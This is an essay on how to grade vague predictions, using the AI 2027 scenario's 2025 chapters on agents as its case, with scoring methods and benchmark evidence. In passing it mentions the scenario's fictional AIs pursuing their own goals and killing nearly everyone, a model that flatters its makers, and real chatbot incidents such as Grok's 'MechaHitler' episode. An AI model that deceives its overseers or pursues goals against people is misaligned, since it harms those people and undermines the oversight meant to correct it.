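# Charitable and strict grading of vague predictions in AI scenarios

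## AI 2027 and what it means to grade a forecast

A narrative forecast is a prediction written as a dated story. It describes what happens in each period instead of giving the probability that an event will happen by a certain date. Writing this way forces an author to work out how one development leads to the next, and more people will finish reading a story than a table of probabilities. But the story usually comes without rules for grading it once the dates have passed, so two careful people can compare the same sentence with the same events and reach opposite verdicts.

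The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published *AI 2027*, a prominent narrative forecast about artificial intelligence, on April 3, 2025. Four people wrote its content. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the organisation. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme at RAND, the policy research institute. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, handled the forecasts about chips. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote their drafts in a livelier style.

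### The scenario and its aims

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) give "predictive accuracy" as their goal. They complain that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague", and they tried to be as concrete and quantitative as they could, even though this meant depicting one future out of many. They wanted people to be able to judge, years later, who had been right. They offered $100 to anyone who found an error, at least $250 to anyone who changed their minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good rival scenario. They also made an open offer to bet against people who disagreed. They invited grading, but the scenario has no set of rules for it.

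The story moves in blocks of several months through 2025 and 2026, then month by month through 2027, and then splits into two endings. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own programming early in 2027. China steals one of its models. AI systems take over AI research, progress speeds up enormously, and by the end of that year the systems are far better than the best humans at every mental task. In the "race" ending the AIs have goals of their own and kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending the company pauses long enough to switch to a safer design. (Even the title caused trouble, since 2027 was the authors' single most likely year and not their median, a distinction that takes up much of the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.)

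AI 2027 calls its forecast through 2026 substantially more grounded than what follows, because for 2025 and 2026 it mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI-driven research starts to change those trends, and the guesses become less certain. As of October 2026, the dates in the more grounded chapters have mostly passed, so those are the chapters people can now grade.

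The mid-2025 chapter of AI 2027 is titled "Stumbling Agents". An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps instead of only answering a question. In the story, companies advertise agents that can order a burrito or add up a spreadsheet, but few people use them. More specialised agents begin to change coding and research out of public view. The AIs of 2024 could follow specific instructions, but those of 2025 "function more like employees". They take requests through office chat programs, make substantial changes to code on their own, and sometimes save hours or days of work. They are also unreliable, and the good ones cost hundreds of dollars a month. In late 2025, a company called OpenBrain is building the largest datacenters ever, enough to train a model with a thousand times the computation used for GPT-4. Its new internal model, Agent-1, is good at many things,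 especially helping with AI research. It is also a capable hacker, and its answers tend to be what its makers want to hear.

Most of this doesn't include numbers, but a few footnotes do. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, quotes a footnote with a forecast that agents in mid-2025 would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland says that a vague statement is more likely to come true, but a specific one gives people something to think with. The AI 2027 team therefore aimed for a story as plausible as it could be at that level of detail, rather than writing down the most likely event at every step. Suppose, he says, that each month brings a 3% chance of something drastic. A writer who always picks the more likely outcome will leave the drastic event out every month. Yet if the months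 are independent, the chance of at least one such event over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%, so a story without one is more likely wrong than right.

The AI 2027 team tried to get the big points right and filled in details that it considered individually unlikely. Lifland gives the example of the AIs' goals. In the story, the AIs come to value for their own sake things that began as useful means to other ends, an outcome he recalls giving perhaps 10% or 20%. A grader who checks the story line by line will sooner or later mark the team down for a detail it never expected to get right, and the text seldom indicates which details those are.

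### A forecasting question and a scenario sentence

People who forecast for sport or for a living mostly work with something much narrower than a story. On Metaculus, a website for predicting future events, users assign probabilities to individual forecasting questions. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* gives the example of whether the United States will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP rankings before 2050. The question specifies an event (a change of rank), a deadline and a source that will publish the answer, and the forecaster supplies a probability.

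The resolution criteria are the rules for what counts as a yes, and the resolution is the decision made after the date has passed. Metaculus wants criteria that leave little room for discretion, and its staff normally reject any question that would take them more than about fifteen minutes to resolve. The staff make the decision, and whoever wrote the question has no say in it.

AI 2027 predicts that in 2025, AIs function more like employees. The claim gives a year but no day by which the change should be complete. Functioning like an employee is a matter of degree, so no single event would settle the claim, and nobody publishes an annual figure for it. It also has no probability, so a reader can't tell whether the forecasters thought it nearly certain or merely likely. There is no neutral judge to rule on it, and the forecasters graded their own 2025 predictions in February 2026. Later that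 year, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they estimated that real progress was about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

### Why a score needs a probability

Forecasters normally measure accuracy with the Brier score, which AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes as the average squared distance from the truth. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, so an 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

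A sentence in a scenario gives no probability to use in place of the 0.8. A grader could make one up, but the two obvious choices give misleading or useless scores. If every sentence counts as a 100% forecast, each hit scores 0 and each miss scores 1, so the average is the share of misses. That treats the authors as certain of things they doubted. In the example of the AIs' goals, if the authors gave the outcome 10% and it doesn't happen, their actual forecast scores 0.01, close to perfect, while the made-up 100% scores 1, the worst possible. If every sentence instead counts as 50%, each one scores 0.25 whatever happens, so the scores can't distinguish an accurate scenario from an inaccurate one.

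Even a stated probability needs company. An article from Wharton, the business school, describes a commentator who called a forecast wrong because a law survived, when the forecast had given the law a 25% chance of surviving. Things with a 25% chance happen a quarter of the time. One outcome can't show whether 25% was the right number, and the way to find out is to collect many forecasts and see how they do together. This is why Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, set out to produce questions in bulk: testing a forecaster takes large numbers of varied questions, along with an accurate resolution for each. (They work at FutureSearch, a company that also supplied independent forecasts for the scenario's background research.)

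Sherman Kent, a revered figure at the CIA, proposed a chart that matched vague phrases to numerical probabilities. According to the Wharton article, the proposal went nowhere at the time, though American intelligence agencies have since accepted it. Such numbers clarify how likely a forecaster thinks an event is, but not what counts as the event. Suppose AI 2027 had given an 80% probability that AIs would function more like employees in 2025. A grader would still need a 1 or a 0 to subtract from the 0.8, and choosing between them would require deciding what "more like employees" means.

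### The clairvoyance test

Forecasters have a standard check for the second kind. They ask whether a clairvoyant could look into the future and give a definite answer without first asking what the words mean. In decision analysis, where the idea comes from, the clairvoyant knows every event and every measurable quantity, past and future, but has no judgment. She can report how many lines of code an AI wrote on a given Tuesday, but not whether that made it like an employee, because that takes judgment.

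Metaculus, which credits the test to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, lists some questions that do not easily pass it, such as whether the US will decline as a world power, whether a given country will be at war, and whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its creators did not supply. The war question is difficult because governments now seldom declare war and instead carry out "special military operations". The guidelines recommend replacing such a question with several measurable ones. For American decline, these could cover the country's GDP ranking, the dollar's place among reserve currencies, and the size of the public debt. A measurable statement that stands in for a loose one is called an operationalization. None of these three measures is the same thing as decline. A country could lose first place in GDP because a much more populous one grew rich, and a grader who relied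 on that question alone would be grading something the forecaster may not have had in mind.

A claim can look precise and still be hard to grade. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recounts a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell dishes made from cultured meat. The bet set a maximum menu price of $100, but near the end of 2021 it was still unclear who had won, because the terms did not define "regularly" or "restaurant". An arbiter had to define them five years after the bet was made.

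### Charitable and strict readings

When a claim fails the clairvoyance test, the grader has to use judgment and can read the claim charitably or strictly. A charitable grader marks it true if it holds under some reasonable interpretation of its words. A strict grader marks it true only if it holds on time and in full under a demanding, literal interpretation.

Suppose someone predicts that "by summer, the new café on the corner will be popular with the locals." In late July, the café fills up on Saturdays, is half empty on weekdays, and gets about half its customers from the office block across the road. One grader calls the prediction true because people clearly like the café, it is summer, and many of the customers live nearby. Another calls it false, reasoning that "by summer" meant by the first of June, when the café was still quiet, that a half-empty café isn't popular, and that office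 workers aren't locals. The graders agree on every fact about the café, and both interpretations of the wording are plausible.

Vagueness makes these two verdicts differ. The charitable grader needs only one reasonable interpretation under which the claim holds, so each vague word gives the claim another way to succeed, while the strict grader treats the same word as another way for it to fail. If the prediction had been that the café would take more than £5,000 in the first week of June, both graders would have checked the till receipts and reached the same verdict.

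A strict reading can miss the truth too, even when it avoids flattering the forecaster. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* gives another example, a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did launch one, but the criteria required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came, so the question resolved as no. The clairvoyant could have answered that question easily, but her answer would have misled anyone who wanted to know whether a missile would be launched. Metaculus tries to prevent such results in its checklist for approving questions, which says that moderators assume a question is about the true answer, and not about what one source publishes, unless the author stresses otherwise.

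One prediction from Kokotajlo's earlier work has been graded both charitably and strictly. In August 2021 he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post in the same year-by-year style, and its record is part of the case for taking the new scenario seriously. On the scenario's front page, Kokotajlo and colleagues count "sweeping AI chip export controls" among the things the post got right. Alexander's launch announcement on his blog Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, lists the same prediction among the post's errors, because the US restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 and the post had predicted this for mid-2024. The prediction came true if it meant that controls would arrive *by* mid-2024, but not if it meant *in* mid-2024. Every chapter of *AI 2027* has a dated heading, which leaves the same ambiguity about the events placed under it.

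## One sentence, several verdicts: "AIs function more like employees"

The date of the claim that AIs "function more like employees" is also ambiguous. The claim appears in the chapter on mid-2025, but the sentence begins "In 2025", so a grader could check it in July or at the end of December. The choice matters because coding agents improved a good deal between those dates. The grader also has to decide which AIs and jobs the claim covers, how closely the AIs must resemble employees, in how many workplaces this must be true, and what baseline to compare them with.

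### What the claim leaves open

In 2025 the word "AIs" covered free chatbots, customer-service bots and coding agents that cost hundreds of dollars a month. The prediction doesn't specify whether the typical AI has to function more like an employee, or only the best ones. Linguists call a statement with no "all" or "some" in front of it a generic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example "people have ten toes". One person with eleven toes refutes "all people have ten toes", but the generic can be true despite exceptions. Likewise, one bad agent doesn't refute the claim about employees, and nobody can say how many good ones would establish it.

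The scenario's next two sentences are about coding and research. A charitable grader can read the claim as covering only those fields, while a strict one can read them as two examples of a change that should also have reached accounts departments and law firms.

Employees also differ from software in several ways. They can work from a one-line request, carry on for days without supervision, remember what went wrong last month, and notice when they are about to make a stupid mistake. An AI can improve at one of these without improving at the others, and the prediction is unclear about which matter most. It is also unclear about how widely the change has to spread. For example, an agent might work like a good junior programmer at one San Francisco start-up but be unknown everywhere else.

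"More like" can mean two things. It may mean that the AIs of 2025 are closer to employees than the AIs of 2024 were. The preceding sentence suggests this, since it describes the 2024 systems as able to follow specific instructions. Or it may mean that the AIs of 2025 are closer to employees than to tools, which fits the following sentence, where coding AIs look increasingly like "autonomous agents rather than mere assistants". The comparison with tools could easily have turned out false. The comparison with 2024 would be false only if AI had not improved, so it could be true even if the AIs of 2025 still fell far short of employees.

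Even if each of these six questions had only two reasonable answers, the claim would have 2⁶ = 64 readings. The AI 2027 team could remove some of them by explaining what they meant, for instance that they had only coding and research agents in mind. Such an explanation can resolve ambiguity, where a word or phrase has several meanings and the speaker can say which one she intended, but it can't resolve vagueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of "child". A speaker can't make it literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it, because the ordinary word has no such cut-off. So the team can tell a grader which comparison they had in mind, but they can't later give "like an employee" a boundary that it lacked when people read it in April 2025.

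### Truth on every reading

Supervaluationism is a well-known philosophical theory for handling claims with many readings. Fine (1975) proposed in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* that a vague sentence is true if it is true on every way of making it completely precise, false if it is false on every one, and neither if it is true on some and false on others. Only ways that respect the ordinary meaning of the words count. In Fine's examples, "Yul Brynner is bald" is true wherever you draw the line for baldness, and "Mick Jagger is bald" is false wherever you draw it. Herbert is a borderline case, so whether "Herbert is bald" is true depends on where you draw the line, and the sentence is neither true nor false.

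Applied to forecasts, it gives three grades. If R is the set of reasonable readings of a claim, then the claim is:

- clearly true if it holds on every reading in R;
- clearly false if it holds on no reading in R;
- undecided if it holds on some and not on others.

A claim is a charitable hit if it is true on at least one reading in R, and a strict hit if it is true on the most demanding one. If the readings can be ordered from least to most demanding, a claim that is true on the most demanding reading is true on all of them. The two graders therefore agree when a claim is clearly true or clearly false, and disagree whenever it is undecided, meaning true on some readings but not others. In those cases neither grader is wrong about the facts, and the verdict should be that the wording doesn't settle the matter.

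Fine's theory also limits how freely a grader may choose. Suppose a blob of paint lies on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both undecided, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because no single way of drawing the line puts the blob on both sides. A grader who has drawn a line for one sentence must therefore keep it for the next. In the paragraph right after the claim about employees, Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the agents are "in practice unreliable". If "employee" means a reliable worker, the chapter contradicts itself, so a critic can't fairly use that meaning to mark the claim wrong. A supporter who wants the word to mean something that impressive has to give up the prediction about unreliability.

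The theory doesn't specify which readings belong in R. Borderline cases have borderline cases of their own, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness, and two graders who both accept Fine's account can still disagree about whether some demanding test is a reasonable reading. But that disagreement is narrower because it concerns what the words could mean to a reader in April 2025, so the graders can argue about it without knowing what happened afterwards.

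### What the principle of charity was for

People who defend a generous grade often appeal to the principle of charity, the rule that we should interpret others in the most sensible way available. Philosophers of language developed it for a different purpose. Neil Wilson, who named it in the late 1950s, wanted to know how we can tell whom a speaker means by a name. His imaginary speaker claims that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, overused a certain Latin construction and was married to Boadicea. Wilson proposed picking the person who makes the largest number of these statements true, which is Julius Caesar, even though he never married Boadicea.

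W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson extended the idea to the translation of unfamiliar languages. If people keep using a strange word when it rains, the best guess is that the word means rain, assuming they are mostly right about what is in front of them. (Davidson admitted that "charity" was a misnomer, since the point was never to be kind.) The method works because the speakers can see the rain, whereas a forecaster in April 2025 could not see what would happen in December. A grader who chooses the reading that makes a forecast come true has assumed that the forecaster was right, which is the question the grading is supposed to answer.

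Charity is still useful in grading because it rules out readings that would have made no sense when AI 2027 was written, such as one on which an AI must draw a salary. It can also make a claim harder to satisfy. Philosophers distinguish several versions of the principle. One tells the interpreter to assume that the speaker's statements are true, and another tells her to assume that the speaker has something interesting to say. If any progress since 2024 is enough to satisfy the claim, AI 2027 predicted almost nothing, so an interpreter who respects the team as forecasters should look for a reading on which they took a risk.

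### Six measurable versions

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) calls this passage "fairly accurate". It cites a statement dated September 2, 2025, that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year and that its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. This is good evidence that programmers and companies would pay for a coding agent, but poor evidence that the agent worked like an employee, because people also spend a great deal on spreadsheets. The revenue also doesn't amount to a change in most workplaces. If every customer had paid $200 a month, $500 million a year would have come from about 208,000 customers, in a world with tens of millions of programmers.

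A better measure of the resemblance is how long a task an agent can finish alone. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives models software tasks and compares the results with the time skilled people need, to estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (released February 2025) and 320 minutes for its Claude Opus 4.5 (released November 2025). A correction in March 2026 cut the values for recent models by up to 20%, which leaves Opus 4.5 with at least 256 minutes. So by the end of 2025 the best agent could do programming tasks that take a skilled person half a day, but it failed about half the time. For an 80% success rate, an earlier version of METR's test put its limit at less than half an hour.

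The scenario also predicted that agents would receive work through the office chat programs Slack and Teams. The AI Futures Project concedes that there wasn't an especially large amount of this in 2025, but says "the spirit of the prediction is correct" because people used agents more and more autonomously. That is fair up to a point, since a worker who gets instructions another way is still a worker. But the use of chat programs was the easiest part of the passage to check, and grading by the spirit meant passing the prediction on its vaguer part even though this part had failed.

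The passage also describes agents "sometimes saving hours or even days". The strongest evidence on saved time came from a randomised trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%.

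That last result is a reason to distrust surveys, including the one the AI Futures Project cites in which Anthropic's technical staff reported a median doubling of their coding speed. But the trial is limited evidence about AIs working as employees, because the developers mostly supervised an assistant instead of handing over whole jobs, they knew their code unusually well, and better tools came out later in the year. An average also can't refute a claim that AI "sometimes" saves hours. If AI adds an hour to each of nine tasks and saves five hours on a tenth, it has sometimes saved hours, even though the developer has lost four hours overall. The grading document mentions the trial as something to watch for its bearing on AI research, but not where it grades the claim about saved hours.

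Outside software the results were much worse. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 freelance projects that clients had paid for. The agents got the same briefs and files as the freelancers, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result in place of the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six, which is far below what a client would expect of a contractor. But most of the projects involved work such as video, design, audio and 3D models, not the coding and research that the scenario describes.

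The strictest version requires noticeable effects at the level of a whole company. Storm, an economist and harsh critic of the AI boom, cites a 2026 survey by Yotzov and colleagues in which around 80% of 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia reported no measurable effect of AI on either jobs or productivity over the previous three years. The survey covers all generative AI, not just agents, and it records what firms noticed, which may lag behind the actual effects.

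| Measurable version of the claim | Evidence about 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Customers pay heavily for a coding agent, and its use grows fast | Claude Code earns over $500 million a year; use up more than tenfold in three months | Hit |
| The best agent finishes half-day programming tasks half the time | Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, or at least 256 after METR's correction | Hit, but only from late November |
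| Companies widely assign work to agents through Slack or Teams | No especially large use, by the authors' own account | Miss |
| AI tools save experienced developers time on average | 16 developers, 246 tasks, 19% longer with AI | Miss, for the tools of early 2025 |
| Agents complete at least a tenth of freelance projects acceptably | 240 projects, 2.5% for the best agent | Miss |
| Most firms notice an effect on jobs or productivity | About 80% of 6,000 firms report none | Miss |

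If all six readings are reasonable, the claim is undecided, but several are hard to defend for this passage. It describes how AIs would behave, not their company-wide effects on jobs and productivity. The word "sometimes" rules out a test of averages, and the examples are coding and research, which makes video editing a doubtful test. Revenue should also be excluded, for the reason about spreadsheets. On the remaining tests, the claim holds for the length of task an agent can handle and fails for the chat programs, so "fairly accurate" is a defensible summary. That verdict is generous mainly because the passage is so hedged ("sometimes", "increasingly", "more like") that it predicts little. If "more like employees" means closer to employees than to tools, the claim stays undecided, since an agent that can work for five hours and fails half the time has a good deal in common with both.

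A grader using evidence from late 2026 would find it much easier to mark the claim correct. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) gives an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of 16 hours or more. But no one was using that model as an employee in 2025, so a grader who counts it is grading a forecast that AIs would function more like employees eventually, rather than in 2025.

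### Sam Altman's agents

A similar forecast received the opposite verdict. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that companies may see a material change in their output that year, as the first AI agents "join the workforce". *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), the AI Forecast Ledger's website of prominent AI predictions, lists this one as missed. As of its September 4, 2026 issue, it had settled five of its eleven forecasts and counted one as a hit, the prediction that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

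In some respects, Altman's prediction claimed less than the AI 2027 team's. He wrote "may", and a statement about what may happen, read literally, is compatible with almost any outcome. He also wrote "first", so a handful of agents would be enough to fulfill the prediction. Fortune (2025) kept the "may" when it reported the prediction, but the AI Forecast Ledger omits it from its label, "AI agents join the workforce in 2025". In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* (Newport, 2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport quotes the full sentence, including "may", and still calls it "a bold prediction". His title presupposes that the prediction failed.

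Altman promised more in another respect, because agents must get results to materially change the output of companies. AI 2027 claimed only that AIs would function more like employees, and plenty of junior employees do that without materially changing their company's output.

People have made Altman's sentence precise in very different ways. According to Newport, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, explained it as ChatGPT "doing things in the real world for you", such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. A product demonstration would nearly be enough to confirm that version. Manifold's play-money prediction market *Is Sam Altman right that we will see AI agents materially change* set a much stricter test. It would resolve yes only if news networks reported mass layoffs of knowledge workers because of AI, or if total factor productivity in American private business grew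 by more than 5% for some reason other than a recession or recovery. Growth in total factor productivity is the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, and it is something like 1% in an ordinary year. Traders gave this a 10% chance, but we can infer little from that about whether they thought Altman was right, because a company's output could change materially without mass layoffs or such a large rise in national productivity.

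The AI Forecast Ledger tries to avoid such trouble by attaching a written rule and dated sources to its verdicts, and it has two AI models check some of the verdicts blind. The rule can still test a different claim from the one predicted. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and he said that people should stop training new ones. The Ledger counts this as met if AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021 and as failed if their numbers kept growing. They grew by 17.3%, from 30,723 to 36,024, so the Ledger marks a miss. But Hinton predicted that AI would be better at the work, and hospitals might well have hired more radiologists even if he had been right. The verdict is probably correct on either test, but the headcount supports it only if we assume that hospitals stop employing people once a machine outperforms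 them.

Some of the gap between "fairly accurate" and "missed" comes from the forecasts rather than the graders. Altman's forecast includes a phrase about output, and the survey of firms bears directly on that phrase but hardly at all on the AI 2027 sentence. Even on output, the evidence is mixed. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, describes AI's effect on the productivity of individual workers as "mixed but generally positive" and its adoption by firms as faster but uneven. A grader could find companies, especially software companies, where agents had changed output, and "companies", like "AIs", is a generic that doesn't specify how many.

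The rest of the difference between the verdicts comes from the graders, as swapping their forecasts shows. Graded by its spirit, with Claude Code's revenue as the evidence, Altman's prediction that the first agents would join the workforce looks at least as accurate as the one about employees. The Ledger marks settled forecasts only as "hit" or "missed", so it would have had to choose one for the AI 2027 passage, even though the Slack detail was wrong and the rest roughly right. A looser judgement avoids this by splitting the claim by kind of work. Looking back at AI 2027 in April 2026, Observer (2026) called the commercial rollout of agents "lackluster" and their progress in research and coding enormous, and credited the scenario with predicting both.

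## Predictions that could hardly fail: "stumbling agents"

The claim about employees is hard to grade because reasonable readings of it lead to different verdicts. The scenario's next paragraph has the opposite problem, since nearly every reading makes it true. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that agents are impressive in theory and in cherry-picked examples but unreliable, that the best ones are expensive, at hundreds of dollars a month, that AI Twitter is full of stories about tasks agents bungled in hilarious ways, and that many companies still find ways to fit agents into their work.

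All of this was true in the summer of 2025, but most of it was already true on April 3, 2025, when the scenario came out. To judge what the team foresaw, a grader has to ask what could have made each part false by the end of that summer.

### The paragraph, clause by clause

AI agents weren't new in April 2025. The start-up Cognition was already selling Devin, a coding agent, and in January OpenAI had released Operator, which uses a web browser on a person's behalf. The chapter mentions Operator as an earlier version of the agents it describes, which is hard to reconcile with its opening claim that the world "sees its first glimpse of AI agents". A strict grader could have marked that claim wrong on the day of publication.

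The agents of April 2025 were also unreliable. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues put Operator's score on OSWorld at 38%, against 70% for a typical person. The prediction that agents would be unreliable could fail only if they became dependable within five months, and even a huge improvement might not have been enough, because "unreliable" has no cut-off. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time still fails about one ten-step task in ten (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10), and someone who relied on it to book flights could fairly call it unreliable. The part about cherry-picked examples was even less likely to fail, because companies choose which examples to show.

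The AI Futures Project graded the whole paragraph "broadly accurate" and added that coding agents were possibly a little more reliable than the team had expected. The sentence was still correct even though the team may have somewhat underestimated the agents' reliability.

If agents were unreliable, stories about their failures were almost certain to appear on Twitter, because people had been posting chatbots' funny mistakes for years.

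The claim about price looks riskier because it contains a figure, but "hundreds of dollars a month" described prices at the time. The team's footnote to the claim lists OpenAI's Pro plan, which "currently" cost $200 a month, and Devin, which cost $500. A price war could plausibly have made the claim false, since the team writes in the same footnote that the cost of any given level of capability falls about fiftyfold a year. At that rate, what cost $200 a month in April 2025 would cost $4 a month a year later. The claim is about the best performance available, though, and a company can keep charging a high price for its newest system while its older ones get cheap. A figure makes a prediction informative only if readers couldn't have looked it up.

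The claim that many companies find uses for agents was the most likely of the four to fail. One reader who replied to the forum copy of the scenario used AI coding tools constantly, but called agentic programmers "effectively useless at real work" and added, "No one is using Devin, lol." Someone with that view might have expected companies to try agents for a few months and drop them. But "many" sets no minimum. There are millions of companies in the world, so a few thousand would probably do. A company can also fit an agent into its work without gaining anything from it, so the firms that reported no effect on jobs or productivity could all count toward the prediction.

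### A tracker with a perfect score

In May 2025 someone posted a tracker of the scenario's predictions, and by July it listed "100% accuracy". On July 18, wingspan (2025) objected in *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* that the tracker's settled predictions were obvious (such as the high price of good agents), very general, or already true, because of Devin and Operator, when the scenario was published. wingspan preferred to grade the chapter on its only two numerical forecasts, both benchmark scores in footnotes, and found agents behind on both. Lifland, speaking only for himself, replied that he mostly agreed with the post.

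His reply also explains why the tracker's score was so high. He wrote that when the team attached figures to "mid 2025", they meant the end of August. A tracker that applied this deadline to the whole chapter could record a hit in May or July, but hardly a miss, because the prediction still had time to come true. Predictions that were already true get settled first, so an early hit rate will be close to 100% for almost any forecast.

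A prediction that is already true when it is made can still be risky. In the chapter on late 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues write that there are no longer any incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when Google's Gemini told a user to die and Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically under the name Sydney. That lull could easily have ended, and arguably it did in July 2025, when Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, started calling itself "MechaHitler". The AI Futures Project lists this as a potential counterexample but hasn't settled on a verdict, because a footnote limited the claim to behaviour that users hadn't prompted, and Grok's was partly prompted.

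The same chapter says that companies train a language model to predict text from the internet, then to follow instructions, and then to obey a written list of goals and rules. The AI Futures Project comments that "this was already true at the time we published" and that "as predictions go, this was an easy one." Both passages described the situation in April 2025, but the one about training was less likely to become false. Companies were very unlikely to change their whole training method within nine months, while one badly behaved chatbot was enough to threaten the claim about incidents.

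### What a correct prediction is worth

Information theory offers a way to measure how informative a correct prediction is. If informed people already gave a claim probability p and it comes true, the outcome carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, where one bit is what you learn from seeing how a fair coin landed. A claim they put at 95% carries about 0.074 bits if it comes true, and a claim they put at 20% carries about 2.32, roughly 31 times as much.

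Nobody polled informed people about agents in April 2025, so the probabilities in this example are guesses:

| Claim about mid-2025 | Probability in April 2025 | Bits earned if true |
|---|---|---|
| Agents are unreliable in practice | 95% | 0.07 |
| People online mock the tasks that agents bungle | 97% | 0.04 |
| The best agents cost hundreds of dollars a month | 98% | 0.03 |
| Many companies find uses for agents | 85% | 0.23 |
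| All four, if independent | 77% | 0.38 |

All four claims came true, so the hit rate is 100%, but together they score less than half as much as one correctly called coin toss. Someone with no foresight who wrote down four things everybody expected had about a 77% chance of getting all four right. The true figure is probably a little higher because the claims aren't independent. If agents are unreliable, people will almost certainly mock them.

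Suppose another forecaster makes four independent claims, each of which informed people put at 20%, and gets two right. Her hit rate is only 50%, but her two hits earn 4.6 bits. That might still be luck, since random guesses among such claims would get at least two of four right about 18% of the time. Adding up the bits from hits and ignoring the misses would also reward anyone who made a hundred wild guesses. A fair score has to compare the forecaster's own probability, q, with the probability informed people gave, p. She earns log₂(q/p) bits if the event happens and log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't, which is negative when q is higher than p. If she says 60% where others say 20%, she gains about 1.6 bits if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't.

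AI 2027 gives no q for its claims, so we can't compute this score for them. But the score can't exceed log₂(1/p), which a forecaster earns by being completely certain and right. AI 2027 therefore couldn't have earned more than about 0.07 bits for predicting that agents would be unreliable.

The answer depends on whose probability we use for p. Someone who believed Sam Altman's forecast that agents would join the workforce would have put the probability of "unreliable" well below 95%, and a reader who laughed at Devin would have put "many companies" below 85%. The paragraph was somewhat informative for both of them.

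### Would a sceptic have written the same?

People mostly grade the early chapters to decide whether to trust the later ones. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an October 2025 forum post, called the mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated", mainly because of benchmark scores that arrived about a month late, and concluded that it would be unwise to dismiss scenarios like this one. One commenter replied that the predictions for 2025 hadn't seemed radical when the team made them, and that even a hardcore sceptic would probably not have been much further off. Another, who described himself as something like such a sceptic, wrote that his expectations about the technology only began to differ much from the scenario's at the start of 2027, and called the rest "more or less priced-in".

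As these replies suggest, a hit supports the scenario over its rivals only if people who believed the scenario gave the claim a higher probability than people who didn't, however surprising the hit was. Suppose believers gave unreliable agents 95% and sceptics gave them 99%, since sceptics thought even less of agents. When the agents turn out unreliable, the odds in favour of the scenario are multiplied by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, so they fall slightly. An accurate prediction of stumbling agents is therefore, if anything, slight evidence for the view that AI is going slowly. Only the claim that companies would find uses for the agents anyway counts in the scenario's favour.

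To do this properly, a grader would need the sceptics' numbers from April 2025, and hardly any exist. In the comments on *Checking in on AI-2027*, its author similarly complained that there were no rival predictions to compare with, and said it would help if somebody wrote a much slower timeline.

### Vague statements and detailed ones

Lifland points out that a vague statement is more likely to come true than a specific one. This follows from the laws of probability, because adding a detail to a claim can never make it more likely. The specific statement may still be the better one to make, depending on how much a correct detail is worth.

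If informed people are right that a claim has probability p, its expected score is p × log₂(1/p) bits, counting only hits. That is 0.07 for a claim at 95%, 0.46 at 20%, and 0.07 again at 1%, with a peak of 0.53 at about 37%. On this crude measure, a near-certainty and a wild guess are equally poor predictions, and the useful ones are in between. The team could have written that some company would be selling an agent for $2,000 a month by August, instead of writing that the best agents would cost hundreds of dollars a month. The $2,000 prediction might well have been wrong, but readers would have learned something about what the team expected.

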